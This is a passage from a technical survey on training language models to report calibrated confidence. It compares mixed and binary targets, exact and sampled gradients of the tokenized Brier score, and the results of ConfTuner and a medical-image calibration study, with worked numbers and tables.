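So far the target has been the outcome $y$. Many methods instead use the success rate over repeated answers to the same question, or a mixture of the two. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which introduced DCPO, points out that the success rate over $G$ answers has the same average as a single outcome but $1/G$ of its variance. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, using eight answers reduces the variance from 0.21 to 0.026.

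Binary and fractional targets differ only by a constant when, as in the earlier comparison, one confidence distribution is scored against all the answers to a question. A model that states its confidence after answering can do better, because its confidence can depend on whether that particular answer contains a mistake. A binary target leads the model to report $\mu$, the chance that this answer is correct given its text. A success rate measured on separate answers leads it to report $p$, the chance that a random answer to the question is correct. Since $p$ is the same for good and bad answers, the model's confidence can't rank the answers to one question.

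The mixed target is $t = \gamma y + (1-\gamma)\,\bar y_{\text{group}}$. Under the squared loss the best report is the average target given what the model can see, which Fan and colleagues work out as

$$c^* = w\mu + (1-w)p, \qquad w = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{G}$$

The second part of $w$ arises because each answer counts toward its own group's success rate. The mixture shrinks the report from $\mu$ toward $p$. A larger group doesn't remove the shrinkage, since $w$ only falls toward $\gamma$.

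Take a question with $p = 0.7$, where three quarters of the answers are sound, with $\mu = 0.9$, and one quarter are flawed, with $\mu = 0.1$. With eight answers per group, the optimal reports are:

| Target | Report on a sound answer | Report on a flawed answer | Brier score | Variance of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| Equal mixture, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.813 | 0.363 | 0.113 | 0.072 |
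| Group success rate, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.725 | 0.625 | 0.182 | 0.026 |

The equal mixture worsens the Brier score by 0.023, about nine times the largest increase from rounding to eleven levels. Its reports are no longer calibrated, because only 10% of the answers given a confidence of 0.363 are correct.

Wang and colleagues prove that a mixed target leaves the optimal confidence for each question unchanged under any strictly proper scoring rule. This is consistent with the shrinkage above because their proposition considers one confidence for the whole question, and the best single value is still 0.7. The equal mixture in the table has the same average, since $0.75 \times 0.8125 + 0.25 \times 0.3625 = 0.7$. When confidence can also depend on the individual answer, they derive the same kind of shrinkage in their appendix, with a weight of 0.51 on $\mu$ for their 50 answers per question. The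 shrunken optimum is more relevant because models usually state their confidence after the answer.

Shrinkage keeps the order of answers to the same question but can reverse the order across questions. With the equal mixture, a flawed answer with $\mu = 0.1$ on the question above gets 0.36. An answer with $\mu = 0.3$ to a hard question with $p = 0.1$ gets 0.21, although it is three times as likely to be correct. Shrinkage may still be worthwhile when training data are limited, because it makes the targets less noisy. Fan and colleagues claim no more than this, and say that lower target variance doesn't by itself establish lower prediction error.

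The question-level guarantee also depends on the loss. DCPO uses mixed targets with an absolute penalty, and Tan and colleagues point out that this penalty is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose that the group is large, the two parts of the target have equal weight, and the model can't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. For the question with $p = 0.7$, the target is 0.85 after a correct answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. The average absolute penalty is lowest at the median target, so the model reports 0.85, which is 0.15 too high. For a question with $p = 0.4$, the median is 0.2, so the model reports a value that is 0.2 too low.

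Wang and colleagues fine-tune with cross-entropy on mixed targets, which has a similar problem. At the optimum, the model reproduces the distribution of the targets, giving a confidence of 0.85 with probability 0.7 and 0.35 with probability 0.3. The expected confidence is 0.7, as their proposition suggests, but greedy decoding gives 0.85. This fine-tuning prepares the model for reinforcement learning, where a spread of values is useful because the model can only learn about the confidences it samples.

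## Gradients: sampled feedback and exact derivatives

How fast training approaches an objective's optimum depends on the gradient. Where the model states its confidence, the gradient has one entry per logit, equal to the change in the loss per unit change in that logit. Training lowers logits with positive entries and raises those with negative entries. In the running example with a wrong answer, the confidence levels 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 have penalties of 0.04, 0.36 and 0.81, and the average penalty is 0.598.

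### Why a written number has no useful derivative

A program can draw a level by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and comparing it with the running total of the probabilities. In the example, it writes 0.2 if the random number is below 0.1, 0.6 if it lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and 0.9 otherwise. Suppose the random number is 0.35, so the model writes 0.6. A small training step might move the upper boundary from 0.40 to 0.41, but the model would still write 0.6 and the penalty would still be 0.36, so the derivative is zero. If a larger step moved a boundary past 0.35, the written value would jump, and the derivative does not exist at a jump. Fan and colleagues use this argument to prove that, with the random number held fixed, the derivative is zero wherever it exists. Greedy decoding has the same problem.

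The average penalty changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change. A useful gradient has to reflect how often the model writes each confidence level, which requires a different calculation.

### The score-function estimator and the exact gradient

Write $\ell_k$ for the penalty of level $k$ and $L = \sum_k q_k \ell_k$ for the average. Once the answer is fixed, the penalties don't depend on the logits, so only the probabilities need differentiating. Since the derivative of $q_k$ equals $q_k$ times the derivative of $\log q_k$,

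$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \sum_k \ell_k\,\frac{\partial q_k}{\partial z_i} = \sum_k q_k\,\ell_k\,\frac{\partial \log q_k}{\partial z_i} = \mathbb{E}_{k\sim q}\left[\ell_k\,\frac{\partial \log q_k}{\partial z_i}\right]$$

The last expression is an average over draws, so a program can estimate it by drawing a level and computing the term in brackets. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. It needs only the value of the penalty, never its derivative, which is why *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) counts it among the most general estimators available. For a softmax, the derivative of $\log q_k$ is $\mathbb{1}[i=k] - q_i$, so a draw of level $k$ gives the estimate

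$$\hat g_i = (\ell_k - b)\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[i=k] - q_i\bigr)$$

The baseline $b$ can be any number that doesn't depend on the draw. It leaves the average unchanged because the second factor averages to zero.

If the program has all the probabilities, it can compute the average itself:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \sum_k q_k\,\ell_k\bigl(\mathbb{1}[i=k]-q_i\bigr) = q_i\,(\ell_i - L)$$

This is the exact gradient of the expected-score loss. Each logit's entry is the probability of its level times the amount by which that level's penalty exceeds the average. In the running example, the entry for 0.9 is $0.6 \times (0.81 - 0.598) = 0.127$. The table compares the exact gradient with the estimates from each possible draw.

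| Draw and its probability | Baseline | Logit of 0.2 | Logit of 0.6 | Logit of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (0.1) | 0 | 0.036 | −0.012 | −0.024 |
| 0.6 (0.3) | 0 | −0.036 | 0.252 | −0.216 |
| 0.9 (0.6) | 0 | −0.081 | −0.243 | 0.324 |
| 0.2 (0.1) | 0.598 | −0.502 | 0.167 | 0.335 |
| 0.6 (0.3) | 0.598 | 0.024 | −0.167 | 0.143 |
| 0.9 (0.6) | 0.598 | −0.021 | −0.064 | 0.085 |
| Exact gradient | | −0.056 | −0.071 | 0.127 |

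The average of the first three rows, weighted by their probabilities, is the exact gradient. For the logit of 0.2, for example, it is $0.1 \times 0.036 - 0.3 \times 0.036 - 0.6 \times 0.081 = -0.056$. The next three rows have the same weighted average.

The gradient estimate from a single draw can be far from the exact gradient. Without a baseline, drawing 0.2 lowers the logit of 0.2, even though 0.2 is the best level the model has. This happens because every penalty is positive, so any level becomes less likely when drawn. The average update still points in the right direction, but only because worse levels get larger penalties. With the average penalty as the baseline, drawing 0.2 raises its logit, but by nine times as much as the exact gradient would. The variance of the estimate, summed over the three logits, is 0.112 without the baseline and 0.036 with it. Even with the baseline, the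 typical error of a single draw is 0.19, which is larger than the exact gradient's length of 0.16.

*Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) describes the usual trade-offs among other estimators for discrete variables. Straight-through estimators keep the drawn value but use a surrogate derivative, which introduces bias. The Gumbel–Softmax method replaces the draw with a smooth blend of the options, and lowering its temperature reduces the bias but can raise the variance. For common discrete variables, no estimator that multiplies the derivative of the penalty by a fixed weight for each value can be exact for every differentiable penalty.

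He and Wu therefore require only that the estimator be exact for polynomials up to a chosen degree. Degree two is enough for the Brier penalty. For the logit of 0.9 in the running example, their estimator gives 0.070, 0.140 and 0.130 for draws of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected value of these estimates under the confidence distribution is the exact derivative, 0.127, and they lie much closer to it than the score-function estimates do. So the penalty's derivative can still be used when the confidence is sampled. But the estimator's weights depend on the averages of $v$ and $v^2$ under the confidence distribution, and a program that can compute those can also compute the exact gradient.

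### Gradients of the other objectives

The score of the mean depends on the logits only through the expected confidence, whose derivative is $q_i(v_i - \bar c)$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{mean}}}{\partial z_i} = 2(\bar c - y)\,q_i\,(v_i - \bar c)$$

In the running example, the gradient of the score of the mean has entries −0.080, −0.062 and 0.142. The expected-score loss equals the score of the mean plus the variance of the confidence distribution, so its gradient also includes the gradient of the variance, whose entries are 0.024, −0.009 and −0.015. The variance penalty lowers the logit of 0.2, the best level for this answer, because 0.2 is the farthest from the mean. After a wrong answer, an overconfident model needs to move probability to such outlying levels, and the variance penalty slows that shift.

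For the two-token readout $c = \sigma(z_H - z_L)$, the derivative of $c$ with respect to $z_H$ is $c(1-c)$. Under the squared loss the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{sq}}}{\partial z_H} = 2(c-y)\,c(1-c)$$

and $z_L$ gets the same with the opposite sign. Under the log loss, the derivative with respect to $c$ is $1/(1-c)$ for a wrong answer and $-1/c$ for a correct one. Multiplying by $c(1-c)$ cancels the denominator and leaves

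$$\frac{\partial L_{\log}}{\partial z_H} = c - y$$

With $c = 0.74$ and a wrong answer, the squared loss gives 0.285 and the log loss 0.74.

### Concentrated starting distributions

Now suppose a model answers wrongly and assigns probability 0.98 to the confidence level 0.9 and 0.01 each to 0.2 and 0.6. The average penalty is 0.798, only slightly below the 0.81 for writing 0.9, so the exact gradient on the logit of 0.9 is only $0.98 \times 0.012 = 0.012$. The gradient on the logit of 0.2 is −0.008, because its large advantage is multiplied by a probability of 0.01. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy toward the lowest level, 0.2, gives a gradient of 0.98 on the logit of 0.9, about 80 times as large as the exact gradient.

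The table shows the gradient on the logit of 0.9 after a wrong answer. For the two-token readout, it shows the gradient on the logit of "high", with $c = 0.74$ in the first case and $c = 0.98$ in the second.

| Objective | Running example | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-score loss | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| Score of the mean | 0.142 | 0.017 |
| Two-token readout, squared loss | 0.285 | 0.038 |
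| Two-token readout, log loss | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Cross-entropy toward 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

The first three gradients shrink as the model becomes more certain of a wrong report, although all three are exact. In September 2026 Wang and colleagues proved a general bound for the Brier penalty. If one level has probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$ is the difference between the best and the worst expected reward, the absolute gradients on all the logits add up to at most

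$$2\varepsilon\Delta \le 2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the total can't exceed 0.04, however wrong the dominant level is. They present this bound as an explanation of why reinforcement learning fails to correct overconfidence. But they differentiate the expected reward, whose gradient is $q_i(\ell_i - L)$ with the sign reversed. The bound therefore applies equally to the tokenized Brier score, which uses the exact gradient.

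How much this slows training depends on the starting point. In a simple example, a model has only the levels 0.2 and 0.9, its answers are always wrong, and training adjusts its two logits directly with a learning rate of 0.1. If the model starts with probability 0.98 on the level 0.9, the exact gradient of the expected-score loss takes about 370 steps to make the two levels equally likely, and cross-entropy toward 0.2 takes about 24. If it starts with probability 0.999 on the level 0.9, the counts are about 6,600 and 40. The expected-score count grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the starting probability of the level 0.2, and the cross-entropy count grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. These counts are only a rough guide for a real model, which shares its parameters across all answers.

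With more than two levels, training can also stall temporarily at the wrong one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studied three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. At the first step, the exact gradient raises the logit of the second-best action more than four times as fast as that of the best, because the second-best is five times as likely. Probability then concentrates on the second-best action, and the gradient toward the best one is small because their rewards differ by only 0.1. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) reports that escaping takes over 7,000 steps. If the first two starting probabilities are swapped, training converges quickly.

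The same can happen with confidence levels. If the concentrated model gave a confidence of 0.6 a probability of 0.018 and a confidence of 0.2 a probability of 0.002, a wrong answer would raise the logit of 0.6 five times as fast as that of 0.2. The model could move from 0.9 to 0.6 and stay there for a long time, even if 0.2 were the right confidence to report.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that the exact gradient eventually reaches the best action. Their bound on the remaining loss after $t$ steps is $1/(p^2 t)$, where $p$ is the lowest probability that the best action has during training. If the best confidence level starts with probability 0.01, the bound is at least $10{,}000/t$. For eleven levels with equal starting probabilities, their bound is $605/t$. The actual loss may be smaller than these upper bounds, but they suggest that a broad starting distribution can matter more than an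 exact gradient. For this reason, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model to use a wider range of confidences before reinforcement learning.

One can also change the gradient, since an unbiased or exact gradient isn't always the fastest. Mei and Osband weight each action's contribution by a factor that nearly removes rare actions with below-average reward. Those actions lower the average and so make a mediocre dominant action look good. In the three-action problem, the modified update escapes much faster from the same start. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) also finds a deliberately biased update more helpful than the true gradient when a policy is stuck near one action.

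The log loss on two tokens avoids the suppression without such changes. If $c = 0.98$ and 70% of the answers are correct, its average gradient on the logit of "high" is 0.28, compared with 0.011 for the squared loss. Cross-entropy with binary labels on a full scale has similarly strong gradients. The expected-score loss has a better optimum for a written number, but its gradient is weaker before training reaches that optimum.

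### Levels that the model never tries

Sampling also makes feedback on rare confidence values infrequent. In the concentrated model, with the average penalty as the baseline, a draw of 0.9 gives a gradient of only about −0.0001 on the logit for 0.2. A draw of 0.2 gives −0.75, but it happens once in a hundred responses. The exact gradient equals the average over these draws, −0.008, after every wrong answer. If the model gave the value 0.2 a probability of one in 100,000, a run with 10,000 responses would have about a 90% chance of never sampling it. The exact gradient would still include it, though its contribution would be tiny.

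Wang and colleagues show that even drawing several confidences after the same answer rarely helps. If each draw has a 1% chance of landing near the true probability of being correct, eight draws all miss it 92% of the time. They also found that during RLCR training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the number of different confidences the model sampled per question stayed low throughout.

Sampling settings can exclude some confidence levels. The score-function estimator is unbiased only if every level the model could use has some chance of being drawn. Fan and colleagues generate their training responses from the 50 most probable tokens at each position. This is harmless for single digits, but if each of 101 percentages were a single token, at least 51 could not be drawn after any given answer.

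### What stays sampled in any case

An exact gradient for the confidence doesn't make the rest of the response differentiable. The model has already sampled its reasoning and its answer, and a checker that returns 0 or 1 has no derivative. If $h$ is the text before the confidence and $r(h)$ is the reward computed from the confidence distribution after it, the gradient of the average reward has two parts:

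$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_h[r(h)] = \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[\,r(h)\,\nabla\log\pi(h) + \nabla r(h)\,\bigr]$$

The first part of the gradient adjusts which texts the model writes and must be estimated from samples. The second adjusts the final number for a given text and is exact for each sampled text. ConfTuner needs only the second part, because it scores the confidence after an answer the model has already given and does not reward the answer itself. CREDO uses both. It trains the readout by differentiation and uses reinforcement learning to train the model's written analysis of possible errors, with a reward of $1-(t-c)^2$ for a correctly formatted response.

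Zhang and colleagues tested how much the exact part contributes in REAL, their method for training models to grade text. They multiplied it by a weight $\beta$, where $\beta = 1$ is the mathematically correct value. Starting from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they got these results, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Weight of the exact part | Pearson correlation with the correct scores | Root mean squared error |
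|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.980 |
| 0.01 | 0.679 | 0.968 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.935 |

The correlation barely changed, while the full weight reduced the error by about 5%. The fine-tuned model had already learned from exact gradients of the same kind, which may have left little to gain, but the correlation changed just as little when training began from a model without that earlier training. Even with $\beta = 0$, the method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning on a written number because the reward for the reasoning uses the expected score. Two chains of reasoning that lead to the same digit can therefore get different rewards if one makes the model more confident in that digit.

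Scoring the distribution can therefore help the sampled part too, because it removes the randomness of the confidence draw from the reward. In the running example, that draw alone gives RLCR's reward a standard deviation of 0.27 after a wrong answer and 0.19 after a correct one. The average rewards for correct and wrong answers differ by 1.48, so the randomness matters little in a group with both. If all the responses are wrong, however, their rewards differ only because of confidence, and much of that difference is chance.

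### The cost of summing over all levels

When every confidence level is a single token, the exact gradient takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already computed all the logits at that position and the sum has at most 101 terms. Li and colleagues trained Llama on percentages, but Qwen and Ministral on digits from 0 to 9. They don't give a reason, but Llama's tokenizer has a single token for each whole number up to 999, whereas Qwen's splits numbers into digits. Zhang and colleagues recommend rescaling wider ranges to 0–9 during training and converting back afterwards. With two reserved tokens, the sum has only two terms.

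A confidence that takes several tokens is harder to average, because the pass that generated the response gives the distribution of the last digit only for the digits already written. Fan and colleagues give this as the reason the average of a written number isn't available from that pass. It is also why the expected value of two digits was an approximation.

For two decimal places, the program would have to evaluate one further position for each of the nine tenths digits that the model didn't write. This adds little computation to a response of several thousand tokens, since all the branches share the text before them. But it complicates the training software, and the extra computation grows tenfold with each further digit. For phrases such as "fairly sure, though I may have misread the question", no complete list of levels exists, so sampling is the only general method.

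### Larger groups and better baselines

The noise from sampled rewards averages out, and with fewer responses than one might expect. Suppose answers like the one in the running example are correct 70% of the time. The exact gradient then has a variance of 0.012, because the outcome varies between answers. Sampling the confidence adds 0.032 if the baseline is the average penalty for that answer. The total is 0.043, so sampling needs a little under four times as many responses to match the precision of the exact gradient. Mixed targets, which Ma and colleagues justify by their lower variance, reduce the noise from the outcome but not the noise from sampling the confidence.

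Zhang and colleagues found that the sampled part of REAL's gradient depends on group size, the number of chains of reasoning sampled per question. REAL reached a correlation of 0.679 with sixteen chains but only 0.637 with four, hardly better than the 0.632 of the model it started from.

GRPO's baseline is worse than the one in the calculation above. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group, in which each response has its own reasoning and answer. Suppose that six of eight responses are correct and all eight have the confidence distribution of the running example. The average RLCR reward is then 0.51. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.2 gets −0.04, the highest reward a wrong answer can get with these levels, but because this is below 0.51, the update makes 0.2 less likely after that answer. Such errors cancel over many draws, but the variance of the gradient after a wrong answer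 is 0.48, higher than it would be without a baseline. The variance would be 0.035 if the reward for the confidence token contained only the Brier penalty. Most of the noise therefore comes from sharing one reward between answer and confidence, and separating the rewards, as DCPO does, removes that part without an exact derivative.

Groups and baselines can't increase a gradient that is small on average. In the concentrated model, the average gradient on the logit of 0.9 is 0.012 for any group size and any constant baseline. GRPO's baseline reduces it slightly, because the group average includes the response's own reward. Wang and colleagues show that this multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size, or by 7/8 for a group of eight. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the expected gradient for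 an input is close to zero whenever the rewards for it vary little, including under proximal policy optimization. The optimizer Adam doesn't solve this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and such inputs still contribute little to that gradient compared with the others.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps, at least when a rare level turns up. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong, and seven write 0.9 while one writes 0.2. The response with 0.2 gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.67 if only the mean were subtracted. It would also get 2.65 for writing 0.8, so the advantage doesn't reflect how much better the rare level was. But if the model puts a probability of 0.98 on the level 0.9, all eight responses write 0.9 in 85% of groups. If their answers are all wrong, the rewards are identical and the update is zero.

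## Supervised training on the distribution: ConfTuner and a medical image study

An exact gradient for the confidence is easiest to use when the answers are fixed before training. Training then requires only a set of graded answers. Li and colleagues trained ConfTuner this way, and Senoglu and colleagues extended its loss to questions about medical images.

### How ConfTuner works

The training questions come from HotpotQA. The model answers each question once, in a sentence or two, and GPT-4o grades the answer as right or wrong. Training on a graded answer then has three steps:

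1. Run the model on the question, the answer and the word "Confidence:", and take the logits for the next token.
2. Compute the confidence distribution over the levels, which are percentages for Llama and digits for Qwen and Ministral.
3. Compute the tokenized Brier score from the grade and update the model by its exact gradient. The update changes only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to the frozen model.

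Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions, which took four minutes on four GPUs. Training on more questions, up to 10,000, brought little further improvement.

The ConfTuner paper compares its method with two earlier training methods, retrained on the same base models. SaySelf takes its target confidences from the agreement among many sampled answers. LACIE trains on preferences between responses that another model has labelled as confident or unconfident. SaySelf used 9 million sampled responses and LACIE used 100,000. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four question sets not used to train ConfTuner, all with greedy decoding.

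| Model | Measure | Untrained | SaySelf | LACIE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ECE | 0.277 | 0.249 | 0.239 | 0.108 |
| | AUROC | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.623 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ECE | 0.378 | 0.341 | 0.340 | 0.287 |
| | AUROC | 0.616 | 0.619 | 0.645 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | ECE | 0.439 | 0.406 | 0.368 | 0.188 |
| | AUROC | 0.522 | 0.574 | 0.580 | 0.681 |

ConfTuner has the best average in every row, though not on every question set. The methods also changed the answers, so the calibration figures describe different sets of answers. Llama answered 74% of the TriviaQA questions correctly before training, 72% after ConfTuner and 54% after LACIE.

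Qwen improved much less than the other two models, even on HotpotQA, the dataset it was trained on. Its ECE there fell from 0.631 to 0.421, while Llama's fell from 0.480 to 0.041 and Ministral's from 0.677 to 0.103. Qwen answered 29% of those questions correctly, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence after training was still about 0.71, far from the optimum that Li and colleagues prove for the loss.

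The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the obvious explanations don't fully account for it. Ministral used the same ten levels and started out more overconfident. All three models received about 250 updates. Ministral's learning rate was three times Qwen's, but Llama's was the same as Qwen's. A concentrated starting distribution would weaken the exact gradient, as in the examples above, but the paper doesn't report the models' starting distributions.

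The choice of training questions also affects calibration. Llama answers about a third of HotpotQA correctly and about 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training it on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA lowered its ECE on GSM8K from 0.128 to 0.075 but raised its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.041 to 0.231. Plausibly, the model had learned in part how often it was right on the training questions.

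### Where ConfTuner's improvement comes from

Li and colleagues also tested P(True), which measures confidence as the probability an untrained model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether its answer is true. For Llama, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.669, almost the same as ConfTuner's 0.674, and on TriviaQA it ranked answers much better, with 0.775 against 0.682. But its ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.108 for ConfTuner.

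So P(True) from the untrained model already recovers nearly all of the improvement in ranking. ConfTuner adds calibration and a number that the model can write out. Using some graded answers to rescale the P(True) values might also have fixed their calibration without changing their order, but the paper doesn't test this.

The comparison with a separate classifier gives a similar result. The classifier was a single linear layer, trained on the final hidden state of a frozen Llama, the vector from which the model computes its logits. Starting from the model's own output weights, it reached an average ECE of 0.131 and an AUROC of 0.656. With random starting weights, its ECE was 0.200. Most of ConfTuner's gain over the untrained model can therefore be achieved without changing how the model processes the question and answer, though training the whole model did somewhat better.

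Much of the confidence also seems to depend on the question rather than the particular answer. When ConfTuner gave its confidence before answering, its AUROC on HotpotQA fell only from 0.738 to 0.726. The drop was larger elsewhere, and the average over all five question sets fell from 0.674 to 0.643.

Changing the number of levels made little difference. Llama had an ECE of 0.041 and an AUROC of 0.738 with percentages, and 0.061 and 0.725 with digits. Rounding a confidence to ten levels introduces much less error than the remaining calibration error, so a finer scale could not help much.

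Training on numerical confidence also improved confidence expressed in words. Without further training, Llama's AUROC with the labels "high", "medium" and "low" was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the original model. The exact gradient acted only on the number tokens, which suggests that training changed something more general than the preference for certain digits.

### The medical image study

Senoglu and colleagues worked with multiple-choice questions about X-rays, microscope slides and other medical images. They trained two models that read images, MedGemma 4B and Qwen2-VL 7B, on 4,000 questions from the OmniMedVQA benchmark. They tested the models on OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA and the much harder MedXpertQA.

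Each training question appears in four versions, which combine the real image or a black one with the original answer options or altered ones. In the altered options, the order changes and wrong options from other questions replace the original wrong ones. Each version has its own target, the fraction correct in ten answers. The complete loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{ES}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{anchor}} + \alpha L_{\text{align}} + \beta L_{\text{KL}}$$

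The expected-score, anchor and alignment losses were defined earlier. The last term penalizes changes in the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, so that training the confidence does not make the answers worse. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

For MedGemma, the researchers chose $\lambda = 0.2$, which gives the anchor four times the weight of the measured accuracy. The combined target of the first two terms, derived earlier, is then $\lambda p + (1-\lambda)/2 = 0.2p + 0.4$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy on the question. This target ranges from 0.4 for questions the model never answers correctly to 0.6 for questions it always answers correctly. Yet the trained model's average confidence on OmniMedVQA was 0.723 for correct answers and 0.317 for wrong ones. The alignment term can explain why these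 averages fall outside that range.

Alignment depends only on the differences in confidence between versions of a question. It can't change their average, but it can spread them apart. Suppose that accuracy is $a_1$ with the image and $a_0$ without it, whichever answer options the model sees, and that the model can give each version its own confidence. Minimizing the first three terms gives confidences $c_1$ and $c_0$ with

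$$\frac{c_1+c_0}{2} = \lambda\,\frac{a_1+a_0}{2} + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}, \qquad c_1-c_0 = \frac{\lambda+2\alpha}{1+2\alpha}\,(a_1-a_0)$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and the chosen $\alpha = 2$, the difference in confidence is 84% of the difference in accuracy; without alignment, it would be 20%.

| Accuracy with the image | Accuracy without it | Confidence with the image, no alignment | Confidence with the image, alignment |
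|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The last two rows have the same accuracy with the image, but the model is trained to be much more confident when the image raised its accuracy. This fits the researchers' aim of tying confidence to the use of evidence, but the combined loss no longer rewards the model for reporting its true probability of being correct. If the model can answer a question from the text alone, the confidence target for that question can't exceed 0.6.

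The researchers chose the $\lambda$ with the highest AUROC among the settings with the best accuracy. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, not their values, which may be why such a strong anchor looked acceptable.

### Results and ablations

Senoglu and colleagues reimplemented ConfTuner for models that read images and trained it on the same 4,000 questions, without the altered versions. In the table, "full" is their complete method.

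| Model and test set | ECE, ConfTuner | ECE, full | Brier, ConfTuner | Brier, full | AUROC, ConfTuner | AUROC, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 0.074 | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.111 | 0.708 | 0.926 |
| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 0.299 | 0.097 | 0.329 | 0.243 | 0.583 | 0.640 |
| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 0.561 | 0.184 | 0.494 | 0.257 | 0.507 | 0.514 |
| Qwen2-VL, OmniMedVQA | 0.068 | 0.136 | 0.148 | 0.143 | 0.860 | 0.884 |
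| Qwen2-VL, PMC-VQA | 0.229 | 0.058 | 0.295 | 0.216 | 0.672 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2-VL, MedXpertQA | 0.360 | 0.314 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.504 | 0.487 |

MedGemma's results on OmniMedVQA show that a method can be worse calibrated but much better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The full method has an ECE of 0.184, against 0.074 for ConfTuner, and an AUROC of 0.926, against 0.708. ConfTuner's average confidence hardly differed between correct answers (0.658) and wrong ones (0.532).

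The full method's calibration error is mostly underconfidence. MedGemma answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, but its average confidence over all answers works out to 0.64. That gap of 0.16 makes up most of the ECE of 0.184, as one would expect from a strong anchor.

The loss alone does not explain the gain in AUROC. MedGemma also answered more questions correctly after training with the full method (80.5%) than after training with ConfTuner (69.3%). On Qwen2-VL, where the two methods had similar accuracy, the AUROC difference was only 0.024.

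A model that always reports 50% confidence has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever its accuracy. On the two benchmarks outside the training data, MedGemma with the full method scored 0.243 and 0.257, so its confidences were about as good as a constant 50%. ConfTuner's were much worse. On MedGemma's original answers, always reporting 50% would also give an average ECE of 0.171 over the three benchmarks, close to the full method's 0.155 and well below ConfTuner's 0.311. A good part of the improvement on unfamiliar questions could therefore come from the anchor pulling confidences toward the middle. Qwen2-VL did better than the constant on PMC-VQA, with a Brier score of 0.216, but not on MedXpertQA.

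The ablations removed one term at a time. Without alignment, MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA fell from 0.926 to 0.736 and its Brier score rose from 0.111 to 0.191, while its ECE improved slightly, to 0.166. These numbers match the calculation above. MedGemma's accuracy in this run was 71.9%, and a model with that accuracy would average a confidence of 0.54 if it followed the anchored targets, which is 0.175 too low.

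Targets between 0.4 and 0.6 also leave only two or three usable levels on a ten-level scale, so many answers must tie. Alignment here corrects a problem that the anchor causes. Testing whether alignment helps on its own would require removing the anchor as well, and neither the main results nor the appendices include such a run.

Without the KL term, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 46.3% to 31.3% on PMC-VQA and from 23.4% to 12.1% on MedXpertQA, and about 22% of Qwen2-VL's outputs on OmniMedVQA no longer stated confidence in the requested format. A loss on the confidence distribution applies to one position in the text, but the update changes parameters used at every position.

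### The missing comparison

Neither study, even in its appendices, includes a run that changes only whether the loss scores the distribution or a decoded value. SaySelf and LACIE differ from ConfTuner in their training data, targets and algorithms. The medical study can't isolate the effect of this choice either, because both ConfTuner and the full method score the distribution.

The methods in the medical comparison also differ in their training data and loss terms. ConfTuner learned from one graded answer to each of 4,000 questions. The full method learned from ten answers to each of four versions of every question, or 160,000 answers in all, and added three loss terms. ConfTuner may also have been poorly tuned for these models. After it was retrained for MedGemma on PMC-VQA, its ECE on that benchmark was 0.468, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.445.

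The two groups also disagree about training targets, and no experiment isolates the effect of that choice from their other differences. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues object that answering a question ten times to measure accuracy requires more computation and adds random noise. They are right about the computation, but a success rate over ten answers is a less noisy target than a single grade.

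A controlled test would compare two training runs with the same model, graded answers, confidence levels and squared penalty. One run would compute the gradient exactly, and the other would estimate it from sampled levels. Both would have the same optimum, so any difference between them would come from noise and training speed. A third run could replace the squared penalty with cross-entropy on the same grades.

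### Training a probability readout

Other supervised methods train a two-token readout, so the model never has to write a number. In Self-REF, Chuang and colleagues use the "confident" and "unconfident" tokens described earlier. They tested it on routing, where a small model answers the questions it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger one.

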